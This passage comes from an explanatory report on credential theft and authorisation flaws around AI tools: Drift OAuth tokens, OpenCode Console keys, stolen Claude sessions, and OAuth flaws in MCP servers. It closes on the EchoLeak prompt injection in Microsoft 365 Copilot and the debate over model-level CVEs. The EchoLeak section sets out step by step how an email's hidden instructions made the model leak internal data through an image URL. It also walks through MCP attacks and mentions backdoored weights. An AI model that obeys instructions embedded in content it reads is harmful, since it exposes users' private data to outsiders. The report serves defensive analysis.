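It is less clear who was responsible for the theft than how it happened. Salesloft said that the campaign did not result from a weakness in Drift. Google said that the problem did not come from a vulnerability in the core Salesforce platform, and that nobody had compromised Google Workspace itself. All three statements may be accurate, but they are about individual products, and the thief came in through the connections between them. Salesloft's statement is also the least reassuring, since the thief took the tokens from Drift's own AWS environment. For a customer, it makes no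 practical difference whether the flaw was in the chat software or in the supplier's handling of its GitHub account.

### Two thefts in 2026

The breach of OpenCode Console in October 2026 had much the same structure. OpenCode is an open-source AI agent for programmers, and its Console service lets a team share access to models. According to *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (Poireault, 2026), the service stores each team's API keys and uses them to send requests, so members never see the keys. This prevents employees from pasting the keys into public code, but it also puts the keys of many teams in one place.

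On 16 October someone gained access to an old system that OpenCode was shutting down. The company warned that this might have exposed stored keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers. It said the incident affected 1.4% of Console users and linked it to a large "distillation attack". Distillation means training a new model on an existing model's answers. This takes a very large number of requests, which an attacker with stolen keys could charge to the keys' owners.

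It is hard to convert 1.4% into a number of people. OpenCode's chief executive claimed about 13 million monthly users in July, but that figure covers all of OpenCode, not just the Console. Evidence of losses comes from users' own reports. *OpenCode 遭攻击* ("OpenCode attacked") (杨, 2026) describes one user with $400 of unauthorised charges from Anthropic and another with a Google bill of about €200 and a suspended project. Some users also said usage alerts from OpenAI and Anthropic reached them before OpenCode's warning.

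OpenCode told users that anyone who had not received its email was unaffected. Safeguard, a security firm whose advice Poireault summarises, recommended that these users review their keys anyway. Elastic's experience with Drift supports this advice, because in the first days of an investigation a supplier may not know everything the thief took.

After thefts of Claude sessions came to light in late August 2026, Anthropic emailed affected users to say that malware on their own computers had copied their login sessions. No supplier was breached. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions*, explains that a website gives the browser a session cookie after login so that the user doesn't have to log in again with every click. A thief who copies the cookie and sends it from another computer looks like a user who has already logged in. As with Drift's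 tokens, a second factor doesn't stop the thief, because it was checked before the cookie was issued.

The malware was general-purpose and also collected saved passwords and other sites' cookies. Anthropic signed the affected users out, removed their saved payment cards and refunded unauthorised charges. Signing users out helps only briefly if the malware is still running, because the next login creates a new cookie for it to copy (Engadget, *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers*).

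A thief can also use one stolen credential to create others. eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Are Hijacking Claude Accounts and Burning Through Paid Usage* (2026) describes Grant De Swardt, a British AI consultant whose recorded usage rose from 45% to 55% of his limit after he had stopped his Claude services. Anthropic told him that someone had used a stolen session key to create OAuth tokens for Claude Code, its programming tool. De Swardt disputes that he was compromised. If Anthropic is right, ending a stolen session may not be enough, and the company may also need to revoke every token the thief created with it.

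Users mostly reported used-up allowances and extra charges, and thieves can resell this kind of access. A stolen session could do more harm if the account has connectors. Anthropic says users need to connect Google Drive only once, after which Claude can use it in any conversation where they turn the connector on. Someone with the session could therefore ask Claude to search the victim's files or mail. By default, Claude asks for approval before it sends an email or shares a file, but the thief can give that approval in a stolen session. Old conversations are also a risk, because when Claude retrieves data through a connector, Anthropic stores that data with the chat. The chat history may therefore still contain the contents of some emails after the victim has disconnected Gmail.

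| | Drift | OpenCode Console | Claude sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the thieves took | OAuth tokens | API keys, according to OpenCode's warning | Session cookies |
| Where they took it from | The supplier's cloud environment | The supplier's old system | Users' own computers |
| What it gave access to | Salesforce records and a few mailboxes | AI models at the owner's expense | The Claude account and possibly linked services |
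| Who could cancel it | Salesloft, Salesforce and Google | Each key's owner, through the model provider | Anthropic |

### Which limits would have reduced the loss

Binding tokens to a network address would probably have been the most effective defence against the Drift thief. Google's report lists 20 addresses, of which 18 were Tor exit nodes, one belonged to AWS and one to DigitalOcean, another cloud company. If Salesforce had accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's own servers, it would have refused requests from all of these except, conceivably, the AWS address. The rule would have to name particular servers, because a rule that trusted every AWS address would have allowed requests from that one.

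UNC6395 might have got round this by sending the queries from Drift's AWS environment, where it already had access. That would have been riskier, because the records of hundreds of companies would have passed through Salesloft's systems, where staff might have noticed them.

A token bound to a device is useless without a secret key that stays on one machine. For Drift, the benefit would have depended on where Salesloft kept the keys. If they were in the same environment as the tokens, the thief would have taken both. Device binding seems better suited to the Claude thefts, in which the thief typically uses the cookie on a different computer, although malware still running on the victim's machine could send requests from there.

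Narrower scopes would have reduced the loss without preventing the theft. Drift's two integrations allow a rough comparison. In Google Workspace, the thief could reach only the accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, which at Elastic meant a single mailbox. In Salesforce, a token could open thousands of support cases. A token that could only create new enquiries and look up contacts would have kept the thief away from those cases and most of the passwords in them. Contact details would still have leaked, and a company that wanted its chat agent to answer questions about open support cases would have needed a broader scope.

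The same idea applies to stored API keys. Safeguard advised OpenCode users to give the Console a separate, restricted key with a spending limit, instead of one that their live products also use. They can then revoke it at once, without first checking what else will stop working.

Expiry would have helped much less, because the thief also had the refresh tokens, and a few queries for 10,000 cases each need not take long. Google still recommended shorter session timeouts to affected Salesforce customers, which would limit how long a thief could use a stolen session. Expiry is more useful against thieves who are slow to use what they steal. Okta, which sells login software, examined a collection of data from infostealer malware and found 1,843 tokens that had not expired when the collection came out on 2 August 2026. With shorter lifetimes, fewer would have been usable by then.

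An inventory of grants lists which outside applications hold tokens for a company's accounts and what those tokens allow. With one, a company that had stopped using Drift could have found the old connection and removed it before August, though the inventory itself would not have stopped UNC6395 from using a Drift token. It would also have saved time after the theft. Elastic could begin its investigation without waiting for a notice because it knew that it used Drift. For the same reason, Google told customers to review every integration on Drift's settings page, not only the one with Salesforce.

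Customers could also have made the stolen records less useful to the thieves by regularly searching their support cases for passwords and keys, deleting any they found and asking the owners to change them. The search that Google recommended works just as well before a breach, and customers can run it without help from Salesloft or Salesforce.

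## Login and permission flaws in remote Model Context Protocol servers

The Drift thief stole tokens that services had issued after a genuine login. In many remote MCP servers, the login process itself is flawed, so an attacker may be able to obtain a new token for someone else's account. Many others require no login at all.

A remote server's login matters because strangers may be able to reach its web address. A local server should normally skip the login sequence and take its credentials from the user's computer, under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* rules (2026). Zhou, Zhang and colleagues found 7,973 live remote servers on the public internet and tested the logins of 119 (*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, 2026).

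### From the first request to a working token

Suppose a developer at the shop wants an AI coding assistant to read the shop's error reports, which an outside monitoring company stores. The company runs a remote MCP server through which assistants can read the reports. The developer pastes the server's address into the assistant, and the assistant's MCP client sends its first request without a token.

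The server refuses the request and replies with the location of a public file. This file names the authorisation server, a program that logs users in and issues tokens. The monitoring company may run this program itself or use another company's. The client then downloads a second file, which lists the authorisation server's addresses and features. Engineers call this stage discovery.

Next, the client needs a client ID, which identifies it to the authorisation server. Each client ID comes with one or more return addresses ("redirect URIs" in the specification), to which the authorisation server may send the result of a login. For an assistant on a laptop, the return address usually points to the laptop.

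In older integrations, developers registered each client by hand. *Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents* (Carleton and Parecki, 2025) explains that this rarely suits MCP, because the server's operator may never have heard of the client, and the server may not have existed when the client's developers released it. Dynamic client registration avoids this problem by letting the client send its name and return addresses to a public endpoint and receive an ID at once, often without anyone approving the request.

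The client then opens the authorisation server's page in the developer's browser, where the developer logs in and approves access. The authorisation server sends the browser to the return address with an authorisation code, a short-lived proof of the approval. The client exchanges the code for an access token directly with the authorisation server and includes that token in every later request to the MCP server.

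Because the authorisation code passes through the browser, another program might intercept it. PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange) is meant to make an intercepted code useless. Before the login, the client creates a random secret and sends the authorisation server only a scrambled version, from which nobody can work out the original. When the client submits the code, it must also send the secret, and the server checks that it matches the scrambled version. An assistant on a laptop can't rely on a permanent password built into the program, because anyone with a copy could extract it.

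PKCE protects only a login that the real client started. If an attacker starts the login, the attacker chooses the secret.

Many MCP servers need a second OAuth flow because the data belongs to another service. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a server for Notion, which stores notes and documents. The MCP server needs its own token from Notion, so it sends the user's browser to Notion for another approval. In this second flow the MCP server is the client, typically with a single client ID that it registered with Notion in advance. The assistant then holds a token for the MCP server, which holds a separate token for Notion. Of the 119 servers in the study, 81 worked this way.

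### How the login rules changed

Anthropic first designed MCP mainly for local tools, and the original version did not require authentication. Four revisions followed in less than two years.

| Version | Main change to the login rules |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No required authentication |
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 with PKCE, and a recommendation to support dynamic registration |
| June 2025 | Servers must name their authorisation server and accept only tokens issued for them |
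| November 2025 | Client metadata documents become the preferred form of registration |
| July 2026 | Dynamic registration deprecated; clients must check which authorisation server sent a reply |

The June 2025 revision made audience checks compulsory, so every server must check that a token is meant for it and reject any that is not. The client must also name the intended server when it requests a token. Without the audience check, a criminal who runs a parcel-tracking server could take the token that the assistant sent there and try it at other servers.

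A server must not pass a client's token to an upstream service. According to the Model Context Protocol security guidance, doing so can bypass controls such as rate limits. It also makes incidents harder to investigate, because the upstream service's logs may show the wrong source for a request.

A client metadata document is a file that the client's developers publish at a web address, which serves as the client ID. The file gives the client's name and permitted return addresses. The authorisation server downloads it and refuses any return address the file doesn't list. An attacker therefore can't use a well-known assistant's ID with their own website as the return address.

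The attacker can still publish a file on their own website and put any name in it. Carleton and Parecki let each operator accept either every client or only those from trusted domains, and they recommend showing the client's domain prominently on the consent page. Their proposal doesn't fully prevent a malicious program on the user's computer from presenting the real assistant's ID and waiting for the code at the same local return address. The underlying standard, *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), was still a draft in July.

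The July 2026 revision addresses a different weakness that arises when one assistant connects to many servers with different authorisation servers. A malicious authorisation server may trick the client into sending it an authorisation code that an honest one issued. The Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026) describes such "mix-up" attacks as more prevalent in this arrangement than in ordinary OAuth. Authorisation servers should now include their identifier in each reply, and the client must compare it with the one it recorded before the login. The protection is incomplete so far because a client may proceed if the authorisation server neither includes its identifier nor advertises that it will.

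Dynamic registration will also remain in use for some time. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), a client should fall back on it only if it has no pre-arranged ID and the authorisation server doesn't support metadata documents. The maintainers plan to remove it from a later version, but their policy requires at least twelve months' notice. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) announced that support for the new version was coming to Claude products, but a new version does not repair servers that are already running.

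Authorisation is still optional in the July 2026 version of the specification. Running a remote server without a login may be careless, but it does not violate the specification.

### Servers with no login

Zhou and colleagues searched for servers using FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected devices and services. They collected 28,715 candidate addresses, sent each an MCP greeting, and identified 7,973 live servers. Two researchers checked a random 100 of these and found one mistake.

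Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone use their tools without authentication. Another 2,428 used OAuth, and 2,312 used a fixed token or API key.

Most of the open servers in a random sample were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive in them, so the first figure doesn't mean that 40% of servers were leaking private data. A server that searches public documentation may not need a login.

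One open server, part of a company's customer management system, exposed real customer data. The operator had meant it for internal use but had not added any authentication, so anyone who could connect could query more than 5,000 records with customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses. The paper does not give the number of open servers the team examined, so this case can't be used to estimate how common such exposure is.

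### Four kinds of OAuth flaw

The researchers then tested 119 of the OAuth servers. They watched the traffic of a real login and sent altered requests, such as one with a different return address, to see whether the server accepted them. They also inspected the consent pages by hand. They confirmed every flaw manually and used their own accounts. Every server had at least one flaw, and the paper reports 325 in total. (Its counts for the nine types of flaw add up to 335, a discrepancy it doesn't explain.)

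| Category | What goes wrong | Servers affected, out of 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic registration | The server accepts any return address from an unknown client, or accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 115 |
| Open client environment | The server lets a client omit or weaken PKCE, or its consent page hides the return address | 102 |
| Common OAuth mistakes | The server accepts an altered return address, lets someone reuse a code, or fails to tie a login to the browser that began it | 34 |
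| Delegated authorisation | The second OAuth flow lacks PKCE, or an attacker can alter the return address inside it | 18 |

The most common flaw, found in 114 servers, was accepting any return address from an anonymous registrant. One of the paper's cases was a server like the one the shop's developer wants to use, which gives AI coding tools access to error reports.

An attacker first registers a client with the authorisation server, with a return address on a website the attacker controls. The server automatically issues a client ID. The attacker puts this ID into a login link and sends the link to the shop's developer, perhaps with a message about an urgent error.

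The link opens the monitoring company's real login page, so checking the web address doesn't help. The developer logs in and approves the request. The authorisation server checks that the return address in the link matches the registered one. It does, because the attacker supplied both, so the server sends the code to the attacker's website. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can read the shop's error reports as the developer.

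PKCE doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker started the login and knows the secret. The audience check doesn't either, because the token really is for this server. A consent page that showed the return address would give the developer a last chance to notice the attack, but 72 of the 119 servers didn't show the address. Seven of the study's nine CVE identifiers were for malicious registration of this kind.

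A second case involved delegated authorisation, where an MCP server sends the user to another service and has to keep track of where to send the result afterwards. Of the 81 servers that did this, 40 put the return address in a value called "state", which travels through the user's browser and comes back at the end. In seven servers, an attacker could replace that address. The upstream service then completed a valid login, and the MCP server forwarded the authorisation code to the attacker. It is safer to keep the return address on the server and send only a random reference number through the browser.

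### How far the 119 servers represent the rest

The researchers started with 2,428 OAuth servers and kept the 1,118 that advertised dynamic registration, since registering by hand with each of the others would have taken too long. They then removed 387 duplicates, 32 servers that needed no authentication, and 7 that returned a result without any user interaction. They could not test a further 573, including 316 behind strict company access controls. This left 119 servers, about 5% of the original 2,428.

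The selection probably raised the number of flaws found. Every server in the sample had dynamic registration, the feature behind the most common flaw, so the 96% rate cannot be applied to the 1,310 OAuth servers that did not advertise it. The 316 servers behind company controls may also have been better protected than average. One passage in the paper treats the fact that all 1,118 servers advertised dynamic registration as evidence of developers' habits, but the team had selected them for that feature. Of the 2,428 OAuth servers, 1,118 (46%) advertised it, which is a more useful figure.

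The PKCE results depend less on this choice, because a server can enforce PKCE regardless of how its clients register. Of the 119 servers, 81 (68%) let a client omit PKCE or use a weak version. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues cite OAuch, an earlier study of 100 ordinary OAuth providers. It found that 97 left at least one known threat unaddressed, and that PKCE could be weakened at 43% of the providers that supported it.

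So it isn't unusual for a study to find some flaw in nearly every OAuth service it examines. The MCP servers do seem worse at enforcing PKCE, but the two samples differ in many ways. By the paper's own counts, open registration is more common than failure to enforce PKCE (114 servers against 81), although the paper suggests that enforcing PKCE would remove the most prevalent flaw. Enforcing PKCE also would not stop the attack on the shop's developer.

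### One approval, many callers

A server with a sound login can still fail if it doesn't connect later requests to the person who logged in. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure caller identity confusion.

Suppose the shop's manager connects an MCP server to Slack, which the company uses for messaging, and the server stores the resulting token. A junior employee, or an outsider who has found the server's address, then uses another program to send the server a request to read a private channel. If the server checks only that it holds a valid Slack token, it will carry out the request with the manager's permissions. Slack cannot detect that someone else made the request, because the token is valid.

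The server has become a confused deputy, like the Tymshare compiler that could write to the billing file when its user could not. The outsider does not need to steal the token, because the server uses it on their behalf. Huang and colleagues found this pattern in real servers for Slack and AWS billing data, which logged in once at startup with powerful credentials and then used them to serve every caller.

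To measure how common the problem is, the researchers collected the source code of 6,137 MCP servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. Their program located the code that runs when a client calls each tool. It then followed the possible paths from that code to a sensitive operation, such as running a command or reading a file, and looked for a permission check that applied to that call. Where the code contained a check but its effect was unclear, the researchers ran the server on their own machine to see whether the call succeeded. They did not test any live service.

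The researchers judged 2,846 servers (46.4%) insecure. The paper's detailed breakdown appears to cover only about 5,400 of the servers, which would put the share nearer 53%. In a manual check of 100 projects, their program's authorisation analysis caught 90–92% of the cases it should have and had a false positive rate of 4–5%.

The headline figure covers more than the Slack scenario. In the breakdown, 242 servers checked authorisation once and stored the result for later calls, which is the clearest match. A much larger group of 1,279 made no checks at all. Another 1,639 checked while running, but relied on shared memory or covered only some calls. (Some servers appear in more than one group.)

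The study also includes local servers, where a missing check often matters less. A local server that takes one key from the computer's settings and serves one user follows the protocol's advice, but the study might still count it as insecure. The attack the researchers describe works only if someone else can reach the server, usually over a network. The 46.4% is therefore better read as the share of published code that would be unsafe if several people could call it.

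The results for popular projects also suggest that many of the flaws are hard to exploit. Among servers with more than 1,000 stars on GitHub, a rough measure of popularity, the program classified about 65% as insecure. A separate preliminary review of 87 MCP-related projects with that many stars found eight with authentication problems that could let an attacker run commands on the server.

The paper's proposed repair is already out of date. It ties each user's permissions to a session, which begins with a greeting between the client and the server. The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol removed both the greeting and the session, so each request is now independent. Under the current guidance, a server that stores information between requests should file it under a user identity taken from the verified token. Each request also includes the client's name, but this doesn't prove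 the client's identity because the client supplies it.

### How a remembered approval helps an attacker

A server can also become a confused deputy during login. The Model Context Protocol guidance describes this attack on "proxy" servers, which give clients access to another company's service. The attack relies on both dynamic registration and the single client ID that the proxy uses with that service.

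Suppose an employee of the shop has approved a proxy's access to the company's document store. The document store saves a cookie in the employee's browser so that the employee doesn't have to approve the proxy again. An attacker then registers a new client with the proxy, gives their own website as the return address and sends the employee a login link.

When the employee clicks the link, the proxy forwards the browser to the document store under its usual client ID. The document store finds the cookie and skips the consent page. The proxy treats this as approval of the new client and sends a code to the attacker's website. The attacker can then exchange the code for a token and read the documents, even though the employee never approved the new client.

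The document store confirmed that the employee had approved the proxy, but only the proxy could detect that the request came from a new client. The guidance therefore requires proxies to record which clients each user has approved and to show their own consent page before forwarding a user. This page must name the client, the permissions it requests and the return address. Ending dynamic registration would also remove one of the conditions for the attack.

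### Who should have prevented the flaws

Huang and colleagues attribute caller identity confusion to the developers of individual servers rather than to the specification, because the protocol lets a server reuse an approval but doesn't specify whose requests the approval covers. This seems fair, since a developer who gives a shared server a manager's Slack token can foresee that other people will call that server.

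Open registration is a harder case because the June 2025 Model Context Protocol specification still recommended supporting dynamic registration. Developers who offered it were following official advice, like the owners of the exposed Google keys. An endpoint that accepts unknown clients also has to accept much of what they submit without verifying it. Carleton and Parecki listed this among the weaknesses of dynamic registration in July 2025, ten months before the study of the 119 servers.

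Developers could still have limited the damage. Zhou and colleagues recommend that authorisation servers accept only return addresses on an approved list, which would have blocked the attacker's website in the example. However, this restriction would also prevent unfamiliar but legitimate web applications from registering by themselves, which MCP's designers wanted to allow. Responsibility for this flaw therefore seems to be shared between MCP's designers, who recommended a risky feature, and server developers, who deployed it without the available restrictions.

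The complexity of the authorisation rules probably contributed to these flaws. The maintainers reported in their announcement of the July revision that developers spend most of their integration time on authorisation (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Carleton and Parecki had warned that adding another form of registration might mean fewer developers implemented the rules correctly.

Several of the companies that Zhou and colleagues contacted acknowledged or confirmed the flaws. Of the eight popular projects in Huang and colleagues' review, two already had CVE identifiers for similar issues and one had released a fix. The other five were still in disclosure when the paper came out, and the maintainer of one promised a fix and later released it.

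These login checks do not help a user who connects to the wrong server. Li and Gao found that four public registries mostly listed links to GitHub and did not keep checking who owned the accounts behind them. In mid-2025, 212 listings led to deleted accounts whose names anyone could register again. Another 304 led to accounts whose owners had renamed them, leaving the old names free. An attacker who registered one of these names could put malicious code behind a listing that users already trusted. These are counts of vulnerable listings rather than actual attacks, as the researchers did not take over any accounts.

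They also searched 5,659 configuration examples on one registry, mcp.so, and found nine GitHub tokens that server owners had published by mistake. Five still worked, and a thief could have used them to alter the owners' code. The registry did not reply to the researchers' report, but when they repeated the search, they found only one token, which had expired. Cursor, an AI coding tool, sometimes ran a tool from the wrong server when two servers had tools with the same name. The company behind Cursor replied to a report of this behaviour and classified it as a functional issue.

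### Identity and limited permission for agents

OAuth was designed for cases where a person approves an application. An AI agent may work for hours after the approval and pass part of the job to another agent. Engineers disagree about whether existing login standards can handle this.

Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, argues that they largely can. The article appeared on the website of the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now hosts MCP. Tabata notes that the July changes all rely on established OAuth practice, and that companies have long managed background jobs that run without a user. The evidence from the 119 servers mostly supports this view, because every category of flaw has a known remedy.

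Raj (2026), in *MCP Server Authentication in 2026*, describes a new MCP extension, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which he dates to 18 June. It lets a company's identity provider, the service that already handles staff logins, grant access to approved servers. Employees then don't have to judge each consent page themselves, and the company gets an inventory of the servers its staff can use. But central approval does not stop an approved server from using one employee's permissions for another employee.

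Existing standards also allow a client to begin with narrow permissions and ask for more when the server refuses an operation, which MCP calls step-up authorisation. Under the July rules, the client should request the new permission along with all those it requested before, so that earlier parts of the task keep working. Permissions can therefore build up over a long job. An agent that starts by reading one folder might finish with a token that can also edit files and send messages, even though the user approved each addition for a different reason.

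Passing work between agents is the least settled problem. Suppose the shop's assistant can read every order and issue refunds, and it asks a courier's agent to find one parcel. The courier's agent should receive permission only to look up that parcel. If it then asks a third agent to check an address, that agent should receive even narrower permission. An ordinary access token doesn't impose these limits, because whoever holds a copy can use all of its permissions.

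Zhou and colleagues summarise several proposals. South and colleagues propose adding agent-specific credentials to OAuth, so that a service could check an agent's limits and later trace who had delegated what to whom. Prakash found many MCP servers without authentication and proposed a separate Agent Identity Protocol. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, considers repeated delegation an unsolved problem, along with narrowing permissions at each step.

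These positions are more compatible than they seem, because Tabata is mainly concerned with how a client obtains access to a server, and the OpenID Foundation with what happens when agents pass that access on. A company can fix its registration and consent pages without waiting for a standard on delegation. Even a complete record of delegation would not protect an agent that follows instructions hidden in a document, because the agent's identity and permissions would still be valid.

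## EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot and the dispute over model-level vulnerabilities

An agent with a secure login and well-chosen permissions can still leak data if it follows instructions in something it reads. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a well-documented example. Copilot is an AI assistant in Microsoft's office software that answers questions using a company's emails, files and chats. In 2025, researchers showed that an outsider could obtain some of this data just by sending an employee an email.

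The flaw's CVE entry, CVE-2025-32711, lists Copilot as the affected product and does not mention the language model inside it. Yet the attack worked only because the model followed the attacker's instructions. Security specialists disagree about whether the CVE catalogue should ever list a model as the product at fault.

### From an outside email to a leaked document

Most public information about the attack comes from its discoverers at Aim Labs, the research arm of a company that sells AI security products. Ravia (2025) gives their account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*. Reddy and Gujral (2025) later analysed the published material in *EchoLeak* but did not reproduce the attack.

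When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the mailbox, files and chats that the employee can open, and adds relevant passages to the prompt. A language model, which Ravia identifies as OpenAI's GPT-4, then writes the answer.

Suppose the shop's manager uses Copilot and an attacker has sent the manager an email. The attack has five steps:

1. The manager asks Copilot about the shop's leave policy. Copilot's search brings up the attacker's email along with internal documents.
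2. A Microsoft filter looks for injected instructions but does not recognise the email as an attack.
3. The model follows the email's instructions and puts sensitive information from the rest of the prompt into a web address.
4. The address appears in Copilot's reply as the location of an image. Copilot is supposed to remove outside links and images, but it misses this one.
5. The manager's browser tries to load the image, which sends the address and the information in it to the attacker. The page's list of approved image sites should have blocked the request, but the list had a gap.

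The researchers called the attack "zero-click" because the manager doesn't have to open the email or click a link. The manager does have to ask Copilot a question that brings up the email, but the researchers' test email came up for questions on various topics. The manager would see at most what looked like a broken image.

A single question could expose only what was in the model's context at the time, such as the documents Copilot had just retrieved and the earlier messages in the chat. That could still be very damaging for a manager who asks about salaries or contracts.

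Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft began repairs in April and finished them on its own servers in May, and both companies published on 11 June. Microsoft told the researchers that the flaw had not affected any customers.

Ravia calls this type of attack an "LLM scope violation", because an email from outside the company made the model use the company's internal data. He compares the email to a program with few privileges that gets a more privileged program to act for it, which makes Copilot a confused deputy.

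Willison's blog post *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025), which shares its title with Ravia's report, describes EchoLeak as a variant of attacks on about a dozen earlier products. Such attacks need private data, text from an attacker and a way to send data out, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Many of the earlier attacks required the victim to click a link, but EchoLeak used an image that loaded automatically.

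### Who could have broken each link

| Link in the chain | Who could have broken it | Would another model have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot retrieves the email with internal documents | Microsoft, by keeping outside email out of such answers | No, because the search comes first |
| The filter passes the email | Microsoft, with a better filter | No, unless Microsoft replaced the filter's own model |
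| The model follows the email | OpenAI, through training; Microsoft, through its choice of model and its prompt | Probably, some of the time |
| The reply contains an outside address | Microsoft, by removing every such address | Only by resisting at the previous link |
| The browser loads the image | Microsoft, with a stricter list of approved sites | No |

Microsoft could have acted at every link in the attack chain, while OpenAI could have acted at only one. Customers had almost no control, since Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack. The answers about other models are inferences, because neither Ravia nor Reddy and Gujral report trying the attack on a different model.

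Reddy and Gujral rated how well eight defences would counter each part of the attack. They expected four to stop data from leaving without a user's click: a list of permitted web addresses, stricter browser rules, a relay that loads only approved images, and human approval before Copilot uses outside content. All four work outside the model. None of the eight involves making the model itself more resistant, though the paper elsewhere recommends training for this.

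These ratings are theoretical, and one looks wrong. According to the paper's table, data would still leak if Copilot used only internal sources by default. But according to the text, the attack "fails by design" if Copilot never uses strangers' emails to answer questions about internal projects. The text is more convincing because, without those emails, the attacker's instructions would never reach the model.

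That defence would also make Copilot less useful, because the shop's manager may well want an answer that compares a customer's complaint with an internal delivery record. Blocking images from unknown websites inconveniences users much less, so the last step was probably the best place to stop the attack.

### NVIDIA's case against CVEs for models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, from September 2025, gives the fullest argument for listing applications rather than models in the CVE catalogue. NVIDIA, an AI chipmaker, also publishes models and frameworks, the software that loads and runs a model's weights, so it has a stake in how the catalogue treats each.

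NVIDIA starts from the CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability, which requires a weakness in a product that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. It proposes that anyone who wants to assign a CVE to a model ask whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that violated one of those security properties, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both questions is nearly always no.

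Its main analogy is with blind SQL injection, in which an attacker extracts secrets from a website's database one bit at a time through a long series of queries. The database answers every query correctly. The fault lies with the website that let a stranger query it, so nobody would record a vulnerability in the database.

NVIDIA applies this reasoning to several kinds of attack, including model extraction, in which someone copies a model's behaviour or part of its weights by sending it many queries. NVIDIA blames the service for allowing unlimited queries or returning too much detail, such as the model's scores for possible next tokens.

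In data leakage, an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data, or gets the model to reproduce it. NVIDIA again considers this normal model behaviour and expects the surrounding system to protect against it. But one remedy it names is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single record has much influence on the result. Developers usually apply it during training, which a company renting a hosted model doesn't control.

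An adversarial input is one that an attacker has designed to produce a wrong or forbidden answer. For example, small changes to a picture of a stop sign may make a vision model read it as a speed limit sign. NVIDIA also counts prompts that bypass a language model's rules as adversarial inputs, and holds the application responsible for detecting or limiting them. EchoLeak would presumably fall into this category.

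The argument is strongest for malicious files. Some model file formats let a file run code when a framework loads it. That code could do the same damage whatever the model's weights were, and converting the file to a safer format removes the risk. With a CVE for the framework, users know exactly what to update.

NVIDIA allows one exception, for deliberately poisoned weights. An attacker who tampers with the training data can plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a secret trigger. The flaw is then in a particular file that users can identify and replace. NVIDIA would still handle many of these cases by checking where models and data come from, but it accepts that a CVE may be worthwhile.

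### The two questions applied to EchoLeak

The answer to the first question depends on what GPT-4 was supposed to do. If its function was to continue whatever text it received, it worked correctly. But model makers also train models to prioritise a developer's or user's instructions over instructions in a document. By that standard GPT-4 failed, and the failure contributed to a loss of confidentiality. NVIDIA's question doesn't settle which standard to use.

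NVIDIA's case is stronger on the second question. Any language model may follow injected instructions, so users would have learned little from a CVE that attributed this weakness to GPT-4. The Copilot entry covered a specific flaw that Microsoft could fix. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft changed how Copilot handles links and images in outside content and added ways to restrict its use of outside messages. Neither change requires a new model.

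But the second question, applied strictly, would also rule out the Copilot entry. The copy of the record in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) has a tag for services that only the vendor hosts. Microsoft had fixed the flaw before it published the entry, so customers had nothing to repair. The entry was useful because customers could learn about a past risk from it, and an entry for a hosted model could be useful in the same way.

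The database analogy also has a limit, because Copilot's developers could not make GPT-4 treat an email purely as data, which is the difference David C stressed. But they could restrict what a manipulated model could do, so the analogy still works as an argument about responsibility.

### What only the model's maker can change

One argument for the opposing case is that many products may share one model, so if its latest version is worse at resisting injected instructions, all of them become easier to attack at once. The shop can write a clearer system prompt, filter incoming email and remove tools that its assistant doesn't need, but it cannot retrain a model that it rents, and it may not know that the model has changed.

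In this respect the model resembles a faulty part that one supplier sells to many car makers. Each car maker can add protection around the part, but only the supplier can improve it. A central record would alert all the buyers to the problem and put some pressure on the supplier to fix it.

The industry is poorly prepared to keep such records. *Building Trust*, a paper from the software company Red Hat (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024), describes problems with tracking and fixing flaws in models, and says there appears to be no process for deciding who owns a model over its lifetime. Ordinary software projects usually have a named maintainer who receives reports and issues new versions.

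Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, in *Position: Mind the Gap*, go further and argue that attempts to adapt existing reporting processes to AI security are "doomed to fail". The team, which includes researchers from IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Germany's federal cyber security office, surveyed nine databases of AI incidents and flaws in June 2025 and found only one that focused on AI security.

One of their reasons is that model makers often keep weights and training data confidential, so an outsider may be unable to reproduce a reported weakness or check that a repair worked. With a conventional program, even a proprietary one, researchers can usually share and inspect the faulty part.

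Another reason is that most attacks on AI are not specific to one model. NVIDIA's second question is based on a similar observation, from which NVIDIA infers that a model-level identifier would add nothing. Bieringer and colleagues instead infer that AI needs a new kind of report, overseen by an independent body. They also expect AI agents to make the problem worse.

Under both positions, the CVE catalogue suits models badly. The disagreement is over whether anything else should record a model's weaknesses. That depends partly on how much models vary, because if all of them were equally easy to deceive, a record of each one's susceptibility would be of little use to a buyer.

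### Tests that change only the model

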